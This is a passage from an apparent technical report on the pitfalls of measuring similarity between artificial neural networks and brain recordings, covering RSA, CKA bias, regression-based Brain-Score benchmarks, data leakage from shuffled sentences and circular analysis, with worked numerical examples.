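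The RSA score is the correlation between the two upper triangles. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, used a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the pairs from most to least similar. To keep a chance fit among the many layers from inflating the result, they picked each network's best layer with one set of images and reported its score on another.

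### An example with eight stimuli

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a brain region separates living things from non-living ones. The stimuli are four animals (a dog, a wolf, a duck and a horse) and four vehicles (a car, a bus, a bicycle and a tractor). The theory's matrix has a 0 for every pair from the same category and a 1 for every pair from different categories. The eight stimuli make 28 pairs, 12 within a category and 16 across categories. In the best possible result, the 12 within-category pairs have the region's 12 smallest distances.

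To find out how surprising this is, the researcher can shuffle the names of the stimuli on one of the matrices, moving each row together with its column, and calculate the correlation again. The p-value is the share of all the possible labellings, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Eight names have 40,320 possible orders, but most of them make no difference here. Swapping the dog with the wolf leaves the theory's matrix as it was, and so does swapping all the living things with all the vehicles. What matters is how the eight items split into two groups of four:

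8! ÷ (4! × 4! × 2) = 35

One of these 35 splits is the real one, so even a perfect result can't have a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.029.

Shuffling the 28 distances instead would be a mistake, because they are not separate observations. Every stimulus appears in seven of them, so if the picture of the dog happened to be unusually bright, all seven of the dog's distances could shift together. There are 30,421,755 ways to choose which 12 of the 28 pairs get the zeros, so shuffling the distances would make the same perfect result seem to have a p-value of about 0.00000003. The valid way to get a smaller p-value is to use more stimuli. Five of each kind allow 126 splits, and ten allow 92,378.

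### Structure that comes from noise or from the task

Noise makes measured distances too large. Suppose a voxel responds identically to a dog and a wolf, but noise makes the measured difference +2 in one scanning run and −1 in another. Straight-line distance squares these differences, giving 4 and 1, and averaging the squares over more runs will not bring them down to the true value of 0. Multiplying the difference from one run by the difference from the other gives −2. Some other pairs of runs will give positive products, and over many pairs the products average out to 0.

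Cross-validated distances use this trick. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend a version called crossnobis. It is the average, over all pairs of different runs m and n, of

(xₘᵢ − xₘⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xₙᵢ − xₙⱼ)

where xₘᵢ is the whole pattern of responses to stimulus i in run m. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives noisy voxels less weight and allows for noise that several voxels share. An estimate can come out negative, which is impossible for a real distance but necessary if the estimates are to average zero when the true distance is zero.

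Noise can distort a correlation between matrices because it doesn't enlarge every distance equally. One reason is the order of events in an experiment. Blood flow responds slowly, so a scan taken after one event still contains some of the response to the event before. Researchers usually estimate the pattern for each event by regression and then compare the patterns. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that this procedure puts spurious structure into the similarity matrix, particularly with fMRI. In the two-step task, for example, a planet always follows a spaceship, so the errors in the estimates for the two events may be related. This can make the patterns look more or less alike than they are. A theory that predicts similar representations for neighbouring stages of the task could then fit the matrix of a brain region that represents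 neither stage.

Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method to reduce the bias. Cross-validated distances also reduce it, as long as the errors in different runs are independent. But if every run presents the events in the same order, and the regression leaves a trace of each response in the next, some bias will remain because that trace recurs in every run and averaging won't remove it.

### Will the result hold for other people and other stimuli?

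Most researchers want to draw conclusions about people and pictures beyond those in their experiment. But many test whether one model beats another by looking only at how much the scores vary from person to person. Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when this test ignores the choice of stimuli. They built pairs of models that were equally good across 1,000 stimuli, then ran simulated experiments with a smaller sample of those stimuli. One model always fit each sample slightly better by chance. Adding people made false positives more common, because it made this chance difference easier to detect. With 40 simulated people, the test wrongly found one model better in 60% of experiments, when the rate should have been 5%.

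Their remedy is a bootstrap, which draws people and stimuli at random from those in the experiment, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores each time. The spread of the results estimates how much the scores would vary in new experiments. A bootstrap over both people and stimuli overstates this spread, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Write P for the variance due to people, S for the variance due to stimuli and N for the noise. Resampling only people gives P + N, resampling only stimuli gives S + N, and resampling both gives P + S + 3N. Schütt and colleagues combine the three:

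2 × [(P + N) + (S + N)] − (P + S + 3N) = P + S + N

They checked the method on simulated scans generated from a known layer of an image-recognition network. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of the simulations. The uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli, so the eight-stimulus example above is much too small. The method depends on realistic assumptions about the scanner. A voxel averages over many neurons, and analyses that ignored this averaging systematically picked the wrong layer.

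Schütt and colleagues expect most models to score above zero, for much the same reason that even networks with random weights predict some brain activity. They use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating a significant score as support for the particular model. They want researchers to compare each model with its rivals and with the noise ceiling.

### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare networks with one another often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for this purpose. CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. Let X be one system's table of responses, with a row for each of n stimuli, and let Y be the other's. To get the similarity of two stimuli, the researcher multiplies their rows together unit by unit and adds up the products. Doing this for every pair gives two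 tables of similarities, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The next step subtracts averages so that every row and column adds up to zero:

K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a table filled with ones. Then

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

with the sums running over every entry. The result is 1 if the two centred tables are the same apart from their scale. Rotating one system's responses, or doubling all of them, leaves the score unchanged.

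Unlike RSA, standard CKA includes the diagonal, and this causes trouble when there are few stimuli and many units. The similarity of a stimulus with itself is then much larger than its similarity with any unrelated stimulus. Both tables are nearly empty away from the diagonal, so they look alike even if the systems have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of unrelated random data. For two systems with P units each, it simplifies to

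CKA ≈ P ÷ (P + n + 1)

With 100 stimuli and 1,000 units, two tables of random numbers should score about 0.91. With 10,000 stimuli they should score about 0.09.

Brain data usually have few stimuli and many voxels, which inflates standard CKA scores. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with recordings from people's visual areas, then shuffled the recordings so that each brain response was paired with the wrong image. Shuffling lowered standard CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. A debiased version of CKA was near zero for shuffled data, random data and the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. Anyone who ran only standard CKA on the unshuffled recordings would have reported a match with both fMRI and MEG. The same bias makes standard scores hard to compare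 between networks of different sizes without a null model.

### High scores from different features

The eight-stimulus example has another problem, which no statistical correction would fix. The researcher's theory is that the brain region separates living things from non-living ones. A rival theory is that it separates things without wheels from things with wheels. The four animals have no wheels and the four vehicles all do, so the 0s and 1s are in the same places under both theories. The theories will therefore get the same score from any brain recording, however many people take part.

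In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in four steps, starting with invented data. They described each object with two numbers and gave the objects to two systems. One system's geometry depended on the straight-line distance between objects, and the other's depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Birds clustered around the point (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1). These clusters are far apart and also lie in different directions, so the two systems' geometries were highly correlated. Dogs and aeroplanes clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction, so the correlation was low. The systems were the same in both cases, so the high correlation for birds and bicycles came from the choice of objects.

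The researchers then trained networks to sort photographs into ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs, and others learned from copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel sorted new images almost perfectly when it was present and were close to chance when it wasn't, so they had learned little besides the pixel's position. For one of these networks, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the ordinary network's distances between categories. On images with the pixel, this network's RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the maximum. When the pixel positions had no relation to the ordinary network's distances, the score was much lower.

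Dujmović and colleagues found that the same trick worked with brain recordings. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images in eight categories. This time the clue was a patch of five by five pixels, with positions that followed the distances in the monkeys' recordings. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a supplement to an earlier version of the work, reports that networks that relied entirely on the patch did not differ detectably from networks trained on ordinary images in how well they matched the monkeys (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.384).

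The researchers had used the brain recordings to place the patches, so a sceptic could object that they had built the match in by hand. In their last study, they answered this objection by placing the pixels by common sense, without consulting the brain data. They used images of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects, which earlier researchers had used to compare brains. They placed all the animate categories near one another, and the faces closer to each other than to the bodies. The resulting networks again matched the human inferior temporal cortex about as well as normally trained ones did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.647), and networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two scores are equal, but a network that has learned to detect a pixel should not score close to a normally trained one.

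This matters for ordinary experiments because real features follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a system that used only texture might have much the same geometry as one that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this explains any published result. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), they argue that such confounds probably exist in the image sets researchers use, but they don't demonstrate this for particular images.

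Mehta and Bonner's results fit the idea that broad categories account for much of the RSA score. They trained hundreds of networks that differed in how many categories they had to tell apart. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes were at least as similar to high-level visual areas, in both people and macaques, as a network trained on 1,000 classes. We therefore can't tell from a high RSA score whether a network was trained on eight classes or a thousand. The choice of categories did matter, because networks trained on classes derived from raw pixel values scored below an untrained network. The main result also held when the researchers predicted voxels by regression, so it isn't specific to RSA.

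Some philosophers would say that the pixel networks represent objects as the brain does, because a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. Paul Churchland defended a similar view in the 1990s. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that representations with identical geometries can have different meanings. One person might place dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another might place them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs would occupy the same position in both spaces, but the two people would think of them differently. If a representation has to carry information about something, as this report's working definition requires, Fodor and Lepore have the stronger argument. A follower of Churchland would also have to accept that a pixel network stops representing objects as the brain does once somebody removes the pixel.

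### Low scores from equivalent codes

RSA can also miss a match. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with four neurons that together represent a direction, such as the way an animal is facing. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its response is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the actual one, or zero if the cosine is negative.

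If the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at 0 degrees activates only the first neuron and a stimulus at 90 degrees activates only the second. Their similarity, measured as in CKA by multiplying each neuron's responses to the two stimuli and adding the products, is 0. If all four preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at a strength of about 0.71. The two stimuli share one of those neurons, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. For a turn of φ degrees, up to 90, the similarity is sin φ × cos φ. A simple readout can recover the direction perfectly whatever the turn is, so the codes are equally good, and which one a brain or network ends up with may be an accident of its history.

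To see whether this happens in trained networks, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input from an internal code. The inputs were 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. In each network, the units preferred different rotations, spread roughly evenly around the circle, but the starting point of this pattern varied between networks. Among networks with 15 active units, how similarly a network represented two inputs 25 degrees apart depended strongly on its starting point (r = 0.76), while reconstruction quality was not significantly correlated with it (r = 0.03, p = 0.56). The further apart two networks' starting points were, the lower their CKA (r = −0.91). A researcher who saw only the CKA scores could have concluded that some networks had learned different solutions, even though they had the same design,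 training and ability.

The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons with equally broad responses cover the circle. In the idealised model, the similarity can vary by at most 0.5 with four neurons and about 0.025 with 16. However, training sometimes gave many units the same four directions, or left only four units active, which brought the effect back. The equivalence also holds only for tasks in which no direction is special. Recognising everyday objects is probably not such a task, since most photographs are the right way up. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the geometry of three widely used image models also changed with rotation, but they claim only that this proves the effect can occur there, not that it is common or important.

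### What better stimuli and statistics can repair

Defenders of RSA can fairly reply that many of these faults come from careless use of the method. Shuffling stimulus labels gives valid p-values, cross-validated distances remove the bias from independent noise, and the bootstrap of Schütt and colleagues accounts for uncertainty from the choice of stimuli. Geometry is also worth knowing for its own sake, because it determines how well any feature can be decoded from a population's activity (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017). If two systems share a geometry, later processing could in principle extract the same information from both.

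Better stimuli can deal with any known confound. Suppose the researcher in the eight-stimulus example replaces the bicycle and the tractor with a spoon and a chair. "Living" still splits the items four and four, but "has wheels" now splits them two and six. The two theories' matrices now differ on 12 of the 28 pairs, and the correlation between them drops from 1 to about 0.17. A brain region can no longer fit both perfectly. Dujmović and colleagues support this use of RSA, in which researchers write down a matrix for each of several clear hypotheses and see which fits best. They object to comparing a brain with a large network on natural photographs, where nobody has written down what either system's geometry depends on.

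Statistical corrections don't help much with those comparisons. The bootstrap estimates results for new stimuli of the same kind, and if living things and wheels never occur together in the original set, they won't in any resampling of it. Researchers can remove a known confound by regression, but they have to identify it first, and a photograph has far more features than anyone can list. Trying several different image sets is a better check, because a match that depends on an accident of one set should weaken on another. However, this check would miss a confound that occurs in natural images generally.

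The argument from decoding is similarly limited, because a shared geometry shows what later processing could extract from the responses to these stimuli, but not what it does extract. The pixel networks' categories were easy to decode as long as the pixel was there. The repairs also don't address the problem of symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that a measure would generally need knowledge of the stimulus space to ignore irrelevant rotations, and that recent methods that might do this need a complete description of the stimulus distribution. Researchers have such a description for 180 rotations of a single character, but not for natural photographs.

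## Predicting brain recordings

The regression score measures how well a weighted sum of a network's activations predicts held-out brain recordings, so it can be high even if only a few of the units are useful. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), by contrast, counts every unit in a layer equally.

### From activations to a score

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, followed a typical procedure with fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. They ran the sentences through a language model and recorded each layer's activations. For every voxel, they used 80% of the sentences to find a weight for each unit, predicted the voxel's responses to the other 20%, and correlated the predictions with the real responses. They did this five times, holding out a different 20% each time, and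 averaged the correlations.

They chose the weights by ordinary least squares, which makes the squared errors on the training sentences as small as possible. This is risky when a layer has more units than there are sentences. GPT2-XL, a language model common in this research, has 1,600 units per layer, and the larger of the two experiments in this dataset had 384 sentences. With so many weights to adjust, the regression can fit the training responses perfectly, noise included, and then predict new responses badly. Most researchers use ridge regression instead, which penalises large weights. It finds the weights w that minimise

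Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ Σ wₖ²

Here yᵢ is the voxel's response to stimulus i, xᵢ is the list of the network's activations for that stimulus, and xᵢ·w is their weighted sum. The first total runs over the training stimuli and the second over the units. If X is the table of training activations and y the list of responses, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

With a single unit, this reduces to w = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ (Σxᵢ² + λ). If Σxᵢyᵢ is 8 and Σxᵢ² is 10, the weight is 0.8 with no penalty and 0.4 when λ is 10. Researchers usually pick λ by trying several values on data kept separate from the final test.

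The last step is to divide the correlation by the noise ceiling. Some papers report the variance explained in the held-out data instead:

R² = 1 − (the model's mean squared error ÷ the error from always guessing the training average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the model gives 97, R² is 0.03. A model that does worse than guessing the average has a negative R².

### Brain-Score

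Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*. Researchers can upload vision and language models for scoring. MIT Quest hopes these comparisons will help explain how the brain produces intelligence and provide "digital twin" models of the brain. The original vision benchmark separately scores how well a network predicts recordings from four areas of the primate visual cortex, from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). It also scores how closely a network's answers about images resemble a primate's.

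The overall score is an average, so it can hide large differences. Suppose two networks both score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 on three of the four brain areas. The first scores 0.5 on the remaining area, V1, and 0.2 on behaviour, while the second scores 0.2 on V1 and 0.5 on behaviour. Both average 0.4, but the first would be the better choice for modelling V1 and the second for modelling behaviour.

By 2026, differences near the top of such rankings had become hard to interpret. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading vision models appeared to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to design images meant to control neurons' firing. The benchmark was also changing. Muzellec (2026) submitted code in February for a new Brain-Score test that predicts a network's activity from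 brain recordings.

Schrimpf's own group now treats the regression as part of the brain model, which Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, define as a vision network plus a learned mapping to the recordings. They use more than 600 models and eight datasets to study how scores improve with more training of the network, more fine-tuning on brain data and a better mapping. Under this definition, a high score reflects the network and the mapping together, so crediting the network alone requires further evidence.

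### How much work the fitting does

Testing on held-out data protects against memorised noise, but it doesn't limit how far the regression can rearrange a network. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks* examines brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places, and network units that are selective in a similar way. Refitting the regression without those units, and then with only those units, showed that they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain regions. A regression can therefore construct the responses of a face-selective region from units that aren't selective for faces.

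Layers with thousands of units give the regression more patterns to combine, so critics suspect that some high scores come from size alone. Size can't be the whole explanation for language models, because Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the models' correlations with fMRI responses remained after the number of dimensions was reduced.

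Researchers also disagree about how flexible the mapping should be. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* argues that there is no evidence that activations and firing rates are linearly related, and proposes a nonlinear mapping. A nonlinear mapping might reveal real relationships that a weighted sum misses. But a sufficiently powerful one could learn the task itself, and would then predict the brain from almost any input that preserved enough of the image. Even with linear fitting, the best-scoring network may not be the right one, a problem that *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examines with simulated data.

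### When the test sentences come from the same passage

A more basic error affected several well-known results about language. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance the noise ceiling allowed. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted the recordings better. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

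The dataset with the perfect score came from people reading short passages, most of them four sentences long, with one brain response per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets. The regression could therefore train on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and be tested on the third. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the words, so a model could score well just by representing neighbouring sentences as similar.

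Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that does nothing else. Each sentence has its own column in a table. A sentence gets a high number in its own column, lower numbers in the columns of its neighbours in the passage, and zeros in the columns of all other passages. In simplified form, the second sentence of a passage might be

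0.5, 1, 0.5, 0

followed by zeros for every other passage. The model contains no information about what any sentence says. With shuffled sentences, it predicted the brain better than GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments, and it accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

Putting each whole passage in either the training set or the test set fixes this problem. The timing model then scores zero, because the columns for a test passage contain only zeros during training and the regression can't fit useful weights for them. GPT2-XL's score falls but stays above zero. Its best layers also change. The early and late layers predicted the brain recordings best with shuffled sentences, but the middle layers did with whole passages. The two sets of layer scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so using the shuffled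 scores to decide which layers most resembled the brain would have led to the wrong choice.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the published follow-up, repeated the comparison with dozens of models on all three of Schrimpf's datasets. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out for testing, the correlation between how well models predicted the next word and how well they predicted brain recordings depended on including two models that give each word the same numbers in every context. Among the 34 models that take context into account, the correlation was not significant in any dataset.

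Models that read only from left to right, as GPT2-XL does, also lost their apparent advantage over models that read in both directions. Part of that advantage came from representing each sentence by the activations at its last token alone, as many researchers had done. In the passage dataset, that token was always a full stop. With last-token activations, 51.1% of the comparisons between the two types significantly favoured the left-to-right models, even with whole passages held out. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or added the activations over the whole sentence, fewer than 10% did.

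Readers often can't tell from a paper's methods section whether the study shuffled its data. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that had shuffled their data, and only Kauf and colleagues had clearly said so.

### What the network adds

Simple explanations can remain even when whole passages are held out. Brain activity may change with a sentence's length or its position in a passage, and a language model's activations contain information about both. Researchers usually account for such features by calculating unique variance, the extra variance explained when the network's activations are added to a regression on those features.

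Suppose a regression that combines the network with word position and length has an R² of 0.20, and one with position and length alone has 0.17. The network adds only 0.03. Suppose also that the network on its own has an R² of 0.15. Then 0.12 of that is variance the simple features can explain too, so they account for

1 − (0.20 − 0.17) ÷ 0.15 = 80%

of what the network explains. A paper that reported only the 0.15 would give no hint of this.

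Feghhi and colleagues applied this calculation to GPT2-XL and the passage data, adding more complex features one at a time. The table shows what share of the variance explained by GPT2-XL each set of features could also explain.

| Features | 96-passage experiment | 72-passage experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The above, plus word meanings without context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
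| The above, plus word senses (a mouse as a device or a rodent) | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The above, plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The last two rows are less damaging to GPT2-XL than they look, because we want a language model to disambiguate words and track sentence structure. The features for sentence structure even came from a language model's activations, averaged over 100 sentences with the same structure and different words. The second row is more serious because it means that a list of words, with no information about how they combine beyond what their pronouns refer to, accounts for most of what GPT2-XL predicts in these data. The result was similar with GloVe, an older set of word meanings, and without the pronoun information.

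The amounts are also small in absolute terms. GPT2-XL alone had an R² of about 0.03 in each experiment, leaving about 97% of the variation in the recordings unexplained. Much of this unexplained variation is noise, but "100% of the explainable variance" gives a very different impression of the same dataset.

Hadidi and colleagues found much the same in the other two datasets. In one, electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded five people reading 52 eight-word sentences. In the other, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. Simple features accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the electrode data and nearly 100% in the story data, where there was little to explain. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved prediction in about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data, 4.7% of electrodes, and none of the brain regions in the story data. Three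 other language models gave similar results. For untrained networks, position and word rate accounted for essentially all the variance explained.

The shared variance may still reflect language processing. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected those data linked the rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. If they are right, word position would be a proxy for a linguistic process. Unique variance shows what the network contributes beyond the rival predictors, and in the worked example the other 0.12 could be credited to either the network or those predictors.

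The estimates also have problems. A regression with thousands of features and a few hundred sentences may overfit and predict worse than one with fewer features, which puts large networks at a disadvantage. Both papers replace negative R² values with zero before averaging. For two voxels with R² values of 0.04 and −0.04, this changes the average from zero to 0.02. Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*) criticised this step when reviewing an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper, because negative values can reveal that an analysis isn't working.

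Nastase agreed that shuffling had undermined the original results, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. The datasets were small and unusual, and the analyses covered only voxels chosen for responding more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Other researchers have found the link between predicting the next word and predicting brain recordings in larger samples, including one with fMRI recordings of 100 people. It also appeared in a study where each person heard five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues limit their published conclusions to the three datasets. Of the 28 language studies they reviewed that used other data, only one had used shuffling.

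Better data seem to make the scores more reliable, but they don't show why the scores are high. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the match came from predicting upcoming words, the layers that predict the brain best might be expected to follow the pattern of surprisal. They followed neither that pattern nor a measure of how much each layer compresses its information. The paper concludes that the match is robust but tells us less about shared computation than many had assumed. Stable word meanings, which people and language models both need, could explain much of the match.

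### Different networks with the same score

In vision, too many networks often pass the test. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs et al., 2021) compared nine networks with fMRI responses to 62 images of objects. The study compared representational geometry instead of predicting each voxel's response, but it still weighted each network's features to fit the brain data, and it tested the fit on new people and new images. Training the networks on object recognition and fitting them to the brain data both improved the match, and after both steps all nine did about equally well.

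This is good evidence for whatever the nine networks have in common, such as processing an image in stages that each combine information from small neighbouring areas, but poor evidence for anything that distinguishes them.

Höfling and colleagues looked for a test that would distinguish networks with similar scores. Each region of the visual brain resembles some other regions more closely than others, and this profile is very stable from person to person. A network layer that matches a region should have the same profile of resemblances to the other regions. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, although they had seemed equivalent when the researchers compared one layer with one region at a time.

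### Predicting the network from the brain

A regression score measures how well a network's activations predict brain recordings. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also tested the opposite direction, using recordings of neurons in the IT cortex of macaques to predict the activations of network units. The stimuli were 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 images of the same objects in styles such as line drawings, according to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

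The best networks explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons' responses predicted many of the networks' units much less accurately. We would expect this if a network contained the features the neurons respond to along with many others. The ordinary regression score ignores these extra features. Muzellec and Kar sorted the units into "common" ones, which the neurons predicted and which were relevant to behaviour, and "unique" ones, which lacked this match with the brain.

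Part of the asymmetry could come from recording only a sample of neurons, since an unrecorded neuron might have predicted a given unit. Muzellec and Kar therefore also predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, and those predictions worked about equally well in both directions. This makes sampling a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that the unique units' features are missing from the whole brain. A network's reverse score also depended on how many dimensions its features had, what it had learned to do, and how well it resisted images altered to fool it.

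Noise enters differently when neurons predict network units than when units predict neurons. A unit gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, so the noise is in the neurons that make the prediction. For the Brain-Score version of the test, Muzellec calculated a ceiling of 0.88 from how consistent the neurons were. AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition network, scored about 0.10 in a trial run.

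These results count against the claim that a network and IT cortex represent images in the same way, since that would require each to be predictable from the other. They don't contradict the weaker claim that networks predict neurons' responses.

### Are benchmarks the right kind of evidence?

Bowers and colleagues had criticized benchmark evidence more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Benchmarks mostly use collections of photographs in which shape, texture, colour and background vary together, so they have the same problem with confounds as RSA. Psychologists separate such features by changing one and holding the others constant, and Bowers and colleagues argued that networks account for almost none of the findings from these experiments. They wanted researchers to focus on explaining those findings instead of competing for the best predictions.

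The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers. DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom work on Brain-Score, objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and that explaining one phenomenon at a time would leave the field fragmented. They proposed adding more comparisons with human behaviour to the benchmark. Golan and colleagues argued that networks have an advantage over most psychological theories because they can make a testable prediction for any image, so researchers can test the same network on natural photographs and in controlled experiments. Linsley and Serre accepted more of the criticism. They argued that networks had come to rely on less human-like strategies as they became more accurate, and that better training could fix this.

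Adding controlled experiments to Brain-Score would answer part of Bowers's complaint, but averaging the scores would weaken their effect. If a benchmark weights 50 tests equally, a network that completely fails one loses at most 0.02 from its overall score. Researchers would need to report results separately for the tests that distinguish rival theories.

Doerig and colleagues defend the use of networks on different grounds, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought scientists should judge a research programme by whether it keeps producing new insights, because its core ideas can rarely be refuted directly. On this view, the failures of today's networks are weak evidence about whether building networks is a good way to study the brain. Like Love and Mok's defence of imperfect models, this is a good reason to keep building networks, but a particular network's failures can still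 count against the claim that it matches the brain.

Researchers have since made the same argument about language models that write out their reasoning. De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, the amount of text such models produced while solving a problem predicted how long people took to solve it. They concluded that the models aligned strongly with human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, reply that the argument assumes a causal link that the correlations don't establish. A problem with more steps could take people longer and lead models to produce more text, even if people and models solved it in different ways.

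Some researchers want to make benchmarks stricter rather than abandon them. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a "NeuroAI Turing Test" that would require a model to match the brain in its internal representations as well as its behaviour. Others see prediction as the start of an investigation. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues for treating networks as biologists treat fruit flies or mice, as systems that researchers can alter to learn how they work.

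The predictive approach is attracting a lot of money. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and other groups released or began building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026. These teams train networks directly on large amounts of brain data and expect the predictions to keep improving, as they did for language models. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

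## When the researcher's own coding puts the theory into the data

Testing on held-out data shows whether a score will hold for new stimuli, but not whether the researcher had already made the theory fit. An analysis is circular when choices based on the same data or on the theory being tested partly determine the result. Researchers can make such choices when they pick which units to measure, build a network, write its inputs, or name what they find.

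### Choosing units because they fit

Suppose a theory predicts a response to each of 40 stimuli, and a researcher searches 1,000 units for ones that follow the prediction. The units' responses are all random numbers. Their correlations with the theory average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a few units will fit fairly well by luck. The ten best will have an average correlation of about 0.41. Averaging those ten units' responses cancels much of their independent noise, so the combined response will correlate with the theory at about 0.82. If the researcher draws new random numbers for the same ten units, the expected correlation is zero.

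Neuroscientists call it double dipping when a researcher uses the same data to choose the units and to test them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave the standard warning about it in 2009. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, quotes their remark that it can occur even when it's hard to see how.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons, but the researchers notice that some neurons fire more afterwards and others fire less. They split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find a significant difference between the groups. Chance alone could produce this difference, because some neurons in the quiet group were only temporarily quiet and their activity would have risen anyway. Activity in the busy group would have fallen for the same reason.

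Researchers rarely say in their papers that this has happened. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* praises an early study by Höfel and Jacobsen for stating that they chose their time windows after inspecting the recordings. More often, researchers alternate for months between looking at the data and running tests, and lose track of which came first.

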